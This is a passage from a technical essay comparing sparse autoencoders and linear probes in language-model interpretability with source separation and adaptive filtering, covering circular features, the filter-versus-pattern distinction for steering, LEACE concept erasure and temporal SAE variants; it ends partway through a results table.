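There is also a theoretical reason to expect linearity near the output. A language model computes the score of each possible next token as the dot product of its final activation h with a fixed vector u for that token. The log-odds between two tokens i and j are then

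log(Pᵢ/Pⱼ) = (uᵢ − uⱼ)·h

Suppose changing a text from English to French shifts these log-odds by the same amounts whatever the text is about. If the differences between token vectors span the whole space, h must change by the same vector every time. In 2021 Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma used similar algebra to show that, under suitable conditions, two models with identical predictions have final activations that differ only by a linear transformation. These arguments apply to the last layer, and they don't show which concepts shift the log-odds this consistently.

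The founding papers on superposition and SAEs stated this assumption openly. Elhage and colleagues presented linearity as a hypothesis and discussed an alternative that packs two numbers into one. For example, 0.37 and 0.52 can become 0.352, which keeps the first digit of 0.37 and both digits of 0.52. They doubted that networks would do this often, because unpacking the numbers takes extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues also explicitly supposed that features combine linearly.

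Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Conjecture tested whether mixing is linear. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks compressed features with a matrix, and Conjecture generated its artificial activations as weighted sums, so mixing was linear by construction. Most later recovery experiments did the same. These experiments show how well SAEs work when mixing is linear, but they provide no evidence that mixing is linear in language models.

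### Days on a circle

In *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) used SAEs to look for features that need more than one dimension. Engels grouped similar atoms into clusters and examined what each cluster reconstructed on its own. In one cluster, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and in another, the months did.

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and co-workers gave them problems such as naming the day two days after Monday. When they changed only the part of the activation that held the day's position on the circle, the answers changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence that models use the circle than its presence alone, which could be a by-product of how often the days appear near one another in text.

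If the days of the week are equally spaced around a circle, neighbours are about 51 degrees apart, and "two days later" is a rotation by about 103 degrees. Adding a fixed vector cannot produce this rotation, because the step from Monday to Wednesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Saturday.

The circle also can't be split into two independent features. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated, but each nearly determines the other. Scaled to variance 1, the coordinate along any direction in the plane has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, so ICA can't use kurtosis to choose a pair of axes. Independent subspace analysis fits better because it allows dependence within groups of sources. Forré notes that this method identifies each group only up to an invertible transformation within the group. It could therefore find the plane of the circle, but not a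 special pair of axes in it.

Engels rightly concludes that this refutes the one-dimensional version of the hypothesis, which claims that every feature is one-dimensional. Features could still add, since an activation could be the sum of a point on the weekday circle and contributions from other features. Olah made a similar argument in 2024, proposing that a representation is linear when its features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling.

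Other research has found more complicated curves. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles for remainders, and use it for addition. In the same year Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads then rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, so that the two align when little space is left. SAE latents also responded to the character count, each over a limited range.

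### Covering a curve with atoms

An SAE has to describe such a curve with straight atoms. Suppose that activations lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1 around the offset, with equally spaced atoms pointing to places on it. If only one latent can be active, the reconstruction error is greatest halfway between two atoms. If two can be active, neighbouring atoms reconstruct every point exactly, but the L1 penalty is also highest halfway between them:

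| Atoms on the circle | Largest squared error, one active latent | Largest L1 cost, two active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 1.0005 |

Two perpendicular atoms could describe the plane if their strengths could be positive or negative. But both columns keep falling as the number of atoms grows, so training favours covering the circle with many atoms, each for a short stretch. Someone inspecting the latents one at a time will find many separate features where the model has one continuous variable. This is another possible cause of feature splitting. It would also explain why larger dictionaries do not settle on a final set of latents, since a curve has no natural number of pieces.

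Lubana and colleagues prove a more general result. If the activations form a smooth surface whose local dimension is at least the number of latents allowed to be active, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for some neighbouring points. Two almost identical activations can then have codes that look unrelated.

### The shapes that encoders can detect

The encoder also imposes a geometry. Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues showed in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that each type of SAE has different built-in assumptions about how concepts are arranged, so it detects some arrangements and misses others.

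A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so it is active for every input on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK encoder, doubling an activation's distance from the offset doubles all the weighted sums and leaves their order unchanged, so the choice of latents depends only on the activation's direction from the offset.

Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction from the offset, at distances 1, 3 and 5. A TopK encoder selects the same latents for all three. A ReLU latent can isolate the nearest or the farthest, but not the middle one, because no single boundary separates it from both others. An encoder that measures the distance to a stored example of each concept could isolate all three.

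Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on concepts that no flat boundary can separate and on concepts that need different numbers of dimensions. The second kind is a problem for TopK because it activates a fixed number of latents for each input. In experiments ranging from toy data to activations from real models, standard SAEs failed to recover concepts whose properties did not match the SAEs' assumptions. SpaDE, a new SAE based on distances, found concepts that the others had missed. But it also makes assumptions, and the researchers argue against looking for one SAE that suits every purpose.

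### When a straight approximation is enough

A short stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight, and source separation has made use of this. Bahram Ehsandoust, Jutten and colleagues differentiated the nonlinear mixture x(t) = A(s(t)) with respect to time, which gives

ẋ = J ṡ

where the dots mean rates of change and J is the Jacobian at the current values of the sources. The rates of change therefore mix linearly, with a matrix that varies as the sources do. If they vary slowly enough, and their rates of change are independent, an adaptive algorithm can keep track of J and separate them.

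An SAE cannot update its dictionary in this way, but it can use different atoms on different parts of a curve, which is enough for many purposes. On the weekday circle, Monday's atom has a reading of 1 for Monday and 0.62 for the two neighbouring days, so a threshold of 0.8 detects Monday perfectly. Subtracting Monday's atom and adding Tuesday's changes Monday into Tuesday. But the approximation is inadequate for explaining how the model calculates with days, because seven separate atoms do not show that "two days later" is a single rotation.

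Adding atoms may not capture everything either. Engels examined the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct and found that SAEs of different sizes and sparsities tended to reconstruct the same tokens badly. If the dictionaries were only too coarse, larger ones should have fixed many of these cases. Engels suspects that SAEs systematically miss some subspaces because the features there are dense, meaning active on most tokens. That would be a failure of the sparsity assumption, and it could occur even if the mixing were perfectly linear.

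## Adaptive filters, noise cancelling and the loss of signal

An adaptive filter compares its output with a target, so it does not need to assume that sources are independent or sparse. Its errors are also easy to calculate. Two results from this older work matter to anyone who reads or edits a model's activations. A filter can remove part of the signal it should keep, and the weights that extract a signal do not show where the signal is.

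### The Wiener solution and least mean squares

Suppose that a filter takes a list of inputs x, computes the weighted sum w·x and compares it with a target t. Its mean squared error is

E[(t − w·x)²] = E[t²] − 2w·p + wᵀRw

where p = E[tx] holds the average product of each input with the target, and R = E[xxᵀ] holds the average products of the inputs with one another. The error is smallest where its gradient, 2Rw − 2p, is zero, which gives

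w = R⁻¹p

This is the Wiener solution, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and it is the same as least-squares regression. The factor R⁻¹ corrects for correlations between the inputs. At the solution, the error e = t − w·x is uncorrelated with every input, because E[ex] = p − Rw = 0.

Calculating R and p takes a long recording. Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, used a shortcut, the least-mean-squares (LMS) rule. It replaces the average gradient with the gradient for the current sample alone, which is −2ex, and takes a small step against it:

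w ← w + 2μex

For example, suppose a filter has one input, a weight of 1 and a step size μ of 0.05. If the input is 2 and the target is 5, the error is 3 and the weight rises by 2 × 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.6. With the new weight of 1.6, the error on the same sample would be 1.8.

Olshausen and Field's dictionary update, D ← D + η(x − Dz)zᵀ, applies the LMS rule to each row of the dictionary, with the latents z as the inputs and the corresponding entry of the activation x as the target.

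### Cancelling noise with a second sensor

In 1971 John Kaunitz, who worked with Widrow at Stanford, demonstrated a noise canceller in a room where noise from a loudspeaker almost drowned out a person's voice. One microphone recorded the voice and the noise together. A second microphone, next to the loudspeaker, recorded mainly the noise. An adaptive filter turned the second recording into an estimate of the noise at the first microphone, and subtracting this estimate left the voice. *Adaptive Noise Cancelling*, which Widrow published with eight co-authors in 1975, became the standard account of the method.

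Engineers call the two recordings the primary and the reference input. If the primary input is s + n and the reference is r, the output is

e = s + n − wr

The primary input serves as the filter's target, so the output of the whole system is the filter's error. Training the filter to minimise this error might seem likely to remove the voice too. But if the voice s is uncorrelated with both n and r, the output power is

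E[e²] = E[s²] + E[(n − wr)²]

The filter cannot change the first term, so the only way to reduce the output power is to remove noise.

This argument fails if the reference also contains some of the signal. A microphone beside a loudspeaker still picks up a voice in the same room, and James (1997) notes the same possibility for biomedical recordings. Let s and n be uncorrelated, each with a power of 1, and let the reference be n + 0.5s. The Wiener weight is the average product of the two inputs divided by the power of the reference:

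w = (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.25) = 1.2

The output is then s + n − 1.2(n + 0.5s) = 0.4s − 0.2n. The canceller has removed more than half of the signal's amplitude and subtracted too much noise. A weight of 1 would have been better, since it removes all the noise and leaves 0.5s. But that output has a power of 0.25, whereas 0.4s − 0.2n has a power of 0.2, so minimising power leads to the worse result.

| Signal leaking into the reference | Weight | Signal in the output | Noise in the output | Output power |
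|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.89 | −0.09 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.006 |

Signal and noise have equal power in the primary input, and the canceller still improves that ratio. With a leak of 0.5, the output has four times as much signal power as noise power. But the output power, which the canceller is trained to minimize, keeps falling as the leak grows. The last row therefore scores best on the training objective, even though almost no signal is left.

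### Signal loss from fast adaptation

A canceller can lose signal even when its reference contains none. In *Signal Cancellation Phenomena in Adaptive Antennas*, Widrow, Duvall and colleagues (1982) traced this loss to fast adaptation. Each LMS correction is proportional to the canceller's output, which includes the wanted signal s, so part of the correction is 2μsr, where μ is the step size and r is the reference. These parts average out over many samples if s and r are uncorrelated. But when μ is large, the weights depend mainly on the last few samples, in which s and r may look correlated by chance.

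To measure the effect, they used a pure tone as the reference and gave the filter two weights, one for the tone itself and one for a copy shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The primary input was another tone, which they stepped through 512 frequencies. When it was close to the reference frequency, the weights never settled. They oscillated at the difference between the two frequencies, which converted the reference into a copy of the primary tone and cancelled it. The canceller therefore removed a narrow band, or notch, around the reference frequency. The measured width of the notch was within 2 per cent of the predicted width, which is

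μC²F/π hertz

where C is the amplitude of the reference and F is the number of samples per second. At 16,000 samples per second and an amplitude of 1, a step size of 0.01 lets the filter adapt in about 3 milliseconds but removes a band 51 hertz wide. A step size of 0.0001 narrows the band to half a hertz, but adaptation then takes about 0.3 seconds.

Adaptive antennas have the same problem. One common design combines several antennas to minimise the output power while keeping a gain of 1 in the direction of the wanted signal. If a strong jammer transmits at the signal's frequency from another direction, the design minimises power by letting in just enough of the jammer to cancel the signal. If the jammer has 100 times the signal's amplitude, a gain of 0.01 towards the jammer is enough to reduce the output to zero, even though the gain towards the signal is still 1.

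In a simulation with a broader signal, the final weights looked ideal because they suppressed the jammer by 40 decibels and had a flat response towards the signal. But the output had a notch at the jammer's frequency, which was visible only in the output's spectrum. With fast adaptation, the distortion had about a quarter of the signal's power.

Kenneth Duvall's remedy kept the wanted signal out of the learning process. A signal from straight ahead reaches all the antennas at once, so subtracting each antenna's reading from its neighbour's removes the signal but not the jammer. One filter learns from these differences, and a second applies a copy of the first filter's weights to the original readings. In the simulation, this reduced the distortion to 110 decibels below the signal.

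### Filters and patterns

Suppose one sensor records x₁ = s + n and another records x₂ = n, as in a noise canceller with a clean reference. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers s, so the weights that extract it are (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although its reading contains no signal.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example to warn researchers who read brain maps from a classifier's weights. They call the weights that extract a source its filter, here (1, −1). The source's pattern is how strongly it appears in each sensor, here (1, 0). A brain-computer interface needs a good filter to decode a paralysed patient's intentions, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because a map of the filter could highlight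 healthy tissue that only helps to cancel noise.

In another of their examples, two classes of data differ only in the first channel. The best linear classifier nevertheless gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. With these weights, the correlation between its output and the class is 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

A filter w for one source can be converted into a pattern by the formula

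a = Σw / Var(w·x)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. If s and n are uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance matrix in the two-sensor example has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the correct pattern. Filter and pattern point in the same direction if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in brain recordings and in activations.

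Neuroimaging researchers have widely adopted this conversion. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, a 2021 methods guide, advises against interpreting filter weights physiologically and describes software that converts them with one line of code.

The conversion cannot correct a bad filter, however. In the leaking canceller, the true pattern of s is (1, 0.5), since half of the signal also reaches the reference. The canceller's filter is (1, −1.2), and the formula turns it into (1, 0), which wrongly implies that the reference contains no signal. The second entry is zero for any leak, because the error of a Wiener filter is uncorrelated with its input, which here is the reference. Haufe and colleagues note more generally that a pattern is only as correct as the separation it comes from.

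### Probes and steering

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. According to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), researchers have used the directions that linear probes find both to detect concepts and to steer. But steering needs a pattern, the direction in which activations change when the concept is present, and a probe's weights are a filter for detecting the concept.

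In the two-sensor example, treat (x₁, x₂) as an activation, s as the concept of interest and n as some other concept. The activation is s(1, 0) + n(1, 1). A probe for s has weights (1, −1), and

(1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1)

Adding the probe's weights to the activation therefore raises s by 2 and lowers n by 1. If s were politeness and n formality, this would make the text more polite and less formal. Adding the pattern (1, 0) instead changes only s.

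Researchers usually estimate a pattern with the difference of means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difference of means is the pattern up to scale when the concept is present in half of the data. A least-squares probe has the direction Σ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference of means. The paper cites Haufe and colleagues, so in this case a lesson from neuroimaging passed directly into interpretability.

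They tested the distinction by training a classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Every landbird in the training images was on land and every waterbird was on water, so the classifier could use the background instead of the bird. To prevent this, they estimated a direction for the background in the activations of DINOv2, an image model, and penalised the classifier for relying on that direction.

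The same toy activation shows why the choice of direction matters. The readout (1, 1) is perpendicular to the probe (1, −1), so a penalty on the probe's direction would allow it. But this readout computes s + 2n, which still depends on s. A readout perpendicular to the pattern (1, 0) can use only x₂, which contains no s.

Fel and colleagues compared a whole range of directions by choosing the one that maximised

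(squared correlation with the concept) × (variance along the direction)^γ

This gives the least-squares probe when γ = 0 and the difference of means when γ = 1, and it approaches the first principal component as γ grows. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, accuracy at γ = 0 was about 61 per cent for a linear classifier and 63 per cent for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly as γ increased and levelled off for γ between 1 and 2. In the main experiments with the same frozen image model, penalties based on the difference of means brought both kinds of classifier above 94 per cent.

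This is strong evidence for the difference of means in one controlled task, though that task used an image classifier and did not involve steering. For language models, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that difference-of-means directions for true and false statements had more causal influence on a model's output than directions from other probes.

The difference of means is flawed too, because it includes everything that tends to accompany the concept. Suppose s is either 1 or −1, and n averages 0.5 when s is 1 and −0.5 when s is −1. Half the difference of means is then (1.5, 0.5), which equals (1, 0) + 0.5(1, 1), so steering with it also raises n. The probe is still (1, −1) and recovers s exactly. The same calculation accounts for feature hedging in SAEs.

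Matched examples reduce this problem. Fel and colleagues estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown once on land and once on water. Subtracting the two activations for the same bird removes most of the bird's contribution, much as subtracting the signals from neighbouring antennas removes the wanted signal in Duvall's design. The two methods are mathematically similar, but nothing suggests that the idea came from antennas.

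Detection has the opposite requirement. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies whether models represent that someone is testing them. It contrasts 16 pairs of prompts to get one direction per layer, which it uses as a probe and, after rescaling, for steering. Such a direction is closer to a pattern than to a filter, so it suits steering better than detection. As a detector, it picks up interference that a trained probe could subtract. In the two-sensor example, reading the activation along (1, 0) gives s + n, whose correlation with s is only 0.71.

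### Removing a concept

Researchers sometimes want to delete a concept from activations, for example to see whether a model still performs a task without it. A simple approach is to project the activations onto the space perpendicular to the concept's direction. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the filter and the pattern together. It estimates the concept's strength with the filter and then subtracts that amount of the pattern:

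x′ = x − (w·x)a

where w is scaled so that w·a = 1. For the activation (s + n, n), with s and n uncorrelated again, the three options give:

| Method | What remains | Correlation of s with the best linear reading | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the filter (1, −1) | (n + s/2, n + s/2) | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Project out the pattern (1, 0) | (0, n) | 0 | 2 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 0 | 1 |

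Projecting out the filter disables one probe, but a new probe can still detect the concept. The other two methods remove all linear information about s, and LEACE changes the activation less.

LEACE has the same form as a noise canceller. The reference is the filter's estimate of the concept, each entry of the activation is a primary input, and the Wiener weights from the reference to those entries are proportional to the pattern. The likeness is again only mathematical, since LEACE grew out of research on removing information such as gender from language models' representations.

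The comparison with a noise canceller is useful because LEACE can fail in the same way, by removing part of the signal it should keep. If the unwanted concept s has a correlation of 0.5 with another concept n, the reference also contains part of n. LEACE then leaves n − 0.5s in both entries, which removes a quarter of n's variance. If the model performs worse afterwards, the cause might be this loss rather than the absence of s. A researcher therefore needs to check what happened to related concepts before concluding that the model was using s.

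LEACE also removes only linear information. Activations that are uncorrelated with a concept can still depend on it, just as a swinging joint's speed depends on its position even though the two are uncorrelated. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the ninth layer of an image model during training, a newly fitted linear probe could barely detect the background there. A nonlinear probe still separated the two backgrounds almost perfectly, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

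### Encoder and decoder directions

ICA gives both a pattern and a filter for every source. Haufe and colleagues note that the patterns are the columns of the mixing matrix and the filters are the unmixing weights. For the two voices with columns (2, 2) and (3, 1), the first voice is s₁ = −¼x₁ + ¾x₂, so its filter (−¼, ¾) is 63 degrees from its pattern (2, 2). The voice is equally loud in both microphones, but the filter gives the first microphone a negative weight to cancel the other voice.

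ICA's filters and patterns coincide after whitening but differ in the original coordinates. For the components in *ICA Lens*, the filter is therefore the direction for measuring a component, and the pattern is the direction for steering with it. A comparison with an SAE should likewise match filters with encoder directions and patterns with decoder directions. Otherwise, two methods that found the same source could appear to have found different ones.

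An SAE learns its patterns without a separate conversion, because it trains its decoder essentially by using least squares to fit the data from the extracted sources. Haufe and colleagues point out that this fit gives the same patterns as their formula. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend the encoder direction for detecting a feature and the decoder atom for specifying which feature a model should not use. They add that the two are the same only when the dictionary is orthogonal.

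Their example of the difference is feature absorption, where they say the encoder points away from features that occur together and the decoder does not. This is right for the general latent, such as the one for "starts with S", but not for the specific latent, such as the one for "short", whose encoder responds only to the specific feature while its atom also contains the general one. Using this atom as the pattern for "short" would therefore also change the information about the first letter, which fits Chanin and colleagues' result for Gemma 2 2B.

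## The assumption that statistics do not change over time

Stationarity, the assumption that statistical properties stay the same over time, is different from independence between successive samples. A steady mains hum is stationary, although each sample nearly determines the next. Tosses of a coin that slowly wears down on one side are independent but not stationary, because the chance of heads drifts. Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) samples are independent of one another and all come from the same distribution.

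SAE training treats tokens as i.i.d. draws. Engineers built adaptive filters for changing conditions, and some source separation methods work only because successive samples are dependent or because their statistics change.

### Following a change

A noise canceller has to keep working when a patient moves or someone carries a loudspeaker across the room. The least-mean-squares rule can follow such changes because it corrects the weights after every sample. A larger step size μ lets the weights adapt faster but also makes them more sensitive to noise in the latest samples.

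Take a filter with one weight, an input that is always 1 or −1, and a target that contains noise of variance 1. Suppose that the ideal weight drifts at random, typically by 0.01 per sample. For small μ, the average squared error of the filter's weight settles at about

μσ² + q/(4μ)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and q = 0.0001 is the variance of each step in the drift. The first term comes from noise and the second from lag:

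| Step size μ | Samples needed to adapt | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | about 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0505 |
| 0.005 | about 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | about 10 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0505 |

The best step size makes the two errors equal. The step should be larger when drift is faster and smaller when the data are noisier. If nothing drifts, shrinking the step towards zero gives the most accurate weights. An SAE's weights no longer change after training, so its step size is effectively zero. This is the right choice only if the statistics of the activations stay the same.

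### Time as a clue

No method can separate independent Gaussian sources whose samples are i.i.d. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2006), in *Semi-Blind Approaches for Source Separation and Independent component Analysis*, list three properties that can make separation possible: the sources are non-Gaussian, their successive samples are correlated, or their distribution changes over time. ICA relies on non-Gaussianity and ignores the order of the samples, so shuffling a recording does not affect its result. Methods that rely on either of the other two properties depend on that order, but they need only covariances, so they also work for Gaussian sources.

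AMUSE, which Lang Tong and colleagues published in 1990, uses the correlation between successive samples. Suppose that two independent Gaussian sources have variance 1, and that the correlation between one value and the next is 0.9 for the first source and 0.3 for the second. After whitening, the data are an unknown rotation of the sources, for example

z₁ = 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂

z₂ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂

The ordinary covariance matrix of z is the identity for every rotation. AMUSE instead computes the covariance between z at one instant and z at the previous instant:

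E[z₁(t)z₁(t−1)] = 0.64·0.9 + 0.36·0.3 = 0.684

E[z₂(t)z₂(t−1)] = 0.36·0.9 + 0.64·0.3 = 0.516

E[z₁(t)z₂(t−1)] = 0.48·0.9 − 0.48·0.3 = 0.288

The eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions it stretches without turning, are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). These are the columns of the rotation, so they separate the sources. The eigenvalues are the two autocorrelations, 0.9 and 0.3. If both sources had an autocorrelation of 0.9, the matrix would be 0.9 times the identity for every rotation, so every direction would be an eigenvector and the method would fail.

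SOBI, which Jutten dates to 1997, makes this failure less likely by using several lags, because sources that match at lag one may differ at lag two. With real data, no single rotation makes all the lagged matrices exactly diagonal, so SOBI searches for the one that comes closest. Dinh-Tuan Pham and Philippe Garat showed that correlated Gaussian sources are separable if their spectra differ.

Lagged covariances could even separate the position and speed of a joint. The correlation between an earlier position and a later speed has the opposite sign to the correlation between an earlier speed and a later position, so averaging the lagged covariance matrix with its transpose cancels them. AMUSE would then work for Gaussian movements, which ICA cannot separate, but it would fail for a joint that swings like a pendulum, because its position and speed have the same autocorrelation.

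In 1995, Kiyotoshi Matsuoka and colleagues used changes in variance instead, and Pham and Cardoso developed the theory in 2001. Suppose the first source has variance 1.5 and the second 0.5 in the first half of a recording, and they swap in the second half. Both have variance 1 overall, so whitening the whole recording leaves the rotation unknown. But the covariance matrix of the first half alone has eigenvectors (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and these eigenvectors give the rotation. The method fails if the ratio of the variances never changes, for example because both sources always get louder or quieter by the same factor.

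Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten consider this method very efficient for speech with echoes. Within a narrow frequency band, speech is close to Gaussian, which weakens ICA, but its loudness still varies. The method still requires the mixing to stay constant.

In 2016 Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka extended the idea to nonlinear mixing, where independence alone permits Darmois's false solutions. Their method, time-contrastive learning, cuts a recording into segments and trains a neural network to tell which segment a data point came from. For Gaussian sources with mean 0 and changing variances, the best classifier's log-odds between segments a and b of equal length are

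log(p_a(x)/p_b(x)) = constant − ½ Σᵢ (1/σᵢ²(a) − 1/σᵢ²(b)) sᵢ²

The mixing function distorts both segments in the same way, so its effect cancels. If the variances change in enough different ways, the network's last hidden layer must contain the squares of all the sources, up to a linear transformation. Linear ICA can then separate the squares if they are independent over the whole recording. The theorem requires invertible mixing, so it does not cover superposition. AMUSE and SOBI cannot handle superposition either, since they return at most one source per dimension.

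### The same prior for every token

An SAE's loss is a sum over tokens, so shuffling the tokens does not change it. In the Bayesian reading of the penalty, as Lubana and colleagues prove, this sum corresponds to the prior

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

where z_t is the code of token t and P is the same distribution throughout. One consequence is that the number of active latents should follow the same distribution at the end of a document as at the beginning.

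They tested this against activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each position in the text, they took activations from many documents, scaled them to length 1 and averaged the squared cosine similarity between pairs. If the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, this average is 1/k, so its inverse estimates the number of dimensions they occupy. The estimate rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the tokens within each document.

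Lubana and colleagues' measurement doesn't establish their conclusion that later activations need more concepts to explain them. If every activation contained one feature, drawn at random from k perpendicular ones, the estimate would still be k. The estimate could therefore rise simply because documents become less alike as they go on, in which case a fixed L0 would be adequate.

They also projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it. With 500 tokens of context, the projection explained up to 80 per cent of the variance. The current activation determines the weights of the projection, so this is not a forecast. If activations varied equally in all of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would explain about 22 per cent of the variance. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so context from an unrelated document would probably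 explain more than that.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) provides clearer evidence of dependence at the level of single latents. After a latent in an ordinary SAE was active, later activations stayed more aligned than usual with its atom. This effect faded faster in a control text made of sentences from different documents, so it depends partly on continuity between sentences. Past latents also helped to reconstruct later activations, but only within the same document.

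An SAE's dictionary is not necessarily wrong just because tokens are not i.i.d. Comon's theorem also holds for sources that are correlated over time, since it does not use the order of the samples. An SAE might likewise learn good atoms from shuffled tokens and miss only the information that their order could have added.

Lubana and colleagues prove that, on a smooth surface, an SAE with no more active latents than the surface has local dimensions must switch latents between some neighbouring points. A topic that develops gradually over a paragraph could then appear as a series of unrelated latents. However, it is unclear how often real SAEs meet this condition, because the proof concerns the neighbourhood of a single activation, whereas their estimate of dimensionality describes all the activations at one position.

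### Separating slow from fast

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation into two parts. An attention module computes the predictable part from the preceding tokens, and an SAE encodes the remaining, novel part with a few latents. The i.i.d. prior applies only to the novel part, and the researchers acknowledge that it is still an assumption.

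They trained it on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared it with several SAEs, including a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each token. Both explained 79 per cent of the variance on web text. On stories, the figures were 73 per cent for Temporal Feature Analysis and 72 per cent for the SAE. The researchers then used a Fourier transform to split the activations into slowly and rapidly changing parts, and measured how similar each code was to either part, on a scale from 0 to 1:

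| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Some of this separation is built in, because the predictable part is a weighted average over earlier tokens, and such averages change slowly. An intervention gives better evidence that the model uses the predictable part. Gemma read a random walk over a grid of nine words and learned which words were neighbours. Editing the predictable part changed the next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words, whereas editing SAE codes did so for none.

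Luo and colleagues retested Temporal Feature Analysis with the same training budget as the SAEs, and it did worse. On Gemma it explained 62 per cent of the variance, compared with 73 per cent for a BatchTopK SAE. Its decoder used an average of 3,678 non-zero entries per token, and keeping only the 20 largest reduced the explained variance to 29 per cent. The method therefore lacks much of the sparsity that is supposed to single out one answer. However, Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival method. The attention module also has about a billion parameters, so it may need more training than an SAE.

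In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) kept a sparse code for every token but changed the loss. They reserved 20 per cent of the latents for high-level features such as the topic. An extra term in the loss makes these latents more similar for two adjacent tokens than for tokens from different texts. Without the comparison with other texts, the latents could satisfy the term by never changing.

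This is close to time-contrastive learning, where a network also has to identify which stretch of data a sample comes from. Bhalla and colleagues cite Hyvärinen and Morioka's work, but that work's guarantee does not apply to an overcomplete dictionary with a one-step encoder.

On Gemma 2 2B, probes recovered the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, better from Temporal SAEs than from other SAEs. They recovered parts of speech about equally well from both kinds, and Temporal SAEs explained 75 per cent of the variance, compared with 76 for a BatchTopK SAE. Bhalla and colleagues also tested a stronger temporal assumption on Pythia-160M, comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour. With probes limited to five latents, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11, but accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10.

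Luo and colleagues' retest only partly confirmed that the high-level latents change more slowly. The measure is the largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower values mean smoother latents:

| Model | Study | High-level latents | Other latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
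| Pythia-160M | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Smoothness may also be the wrong property to look for. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, observe that latents for concepts are often active at scattered positions. A text can be about cars throughout, even if the latent for cars is active on only one word in twenty. They therefore trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole conversation turn.

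In one example, a chatbot said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had a latent for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary SAE yielded only latents for digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues picked their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast.

### What averaging loses

Luo and colleagues' own method, the Persistent SAE, gives each latent a memory:

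h(t) = λh(t−1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

Here a(t) is the latent's activity on the current token, and the decoder takes h(t) as input. Each latent has its own λ between 0 and 1, learned in training. With λ = 0.9, h is roughly an average of a over the last ten tokens. The factor 1 − λ acts as a step size, with the same trade-off as in adaptive filtering. A λ closer to 1 averages out more noise but makes h slower to respond when the topic changes.

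One of their comparisons shows this trade-off well. They joined passages on different exam subjects and trained probes to identify the subject at each token, scoring them by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Besides the Persistent SAE, they tested an ordinary SAE for Gemma whose latents they averaged over time after training:

| Latents | AUC, all latents | AUC, 1 per cent of latents | Variance explained |
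|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.79 | 0.52 | 73% |
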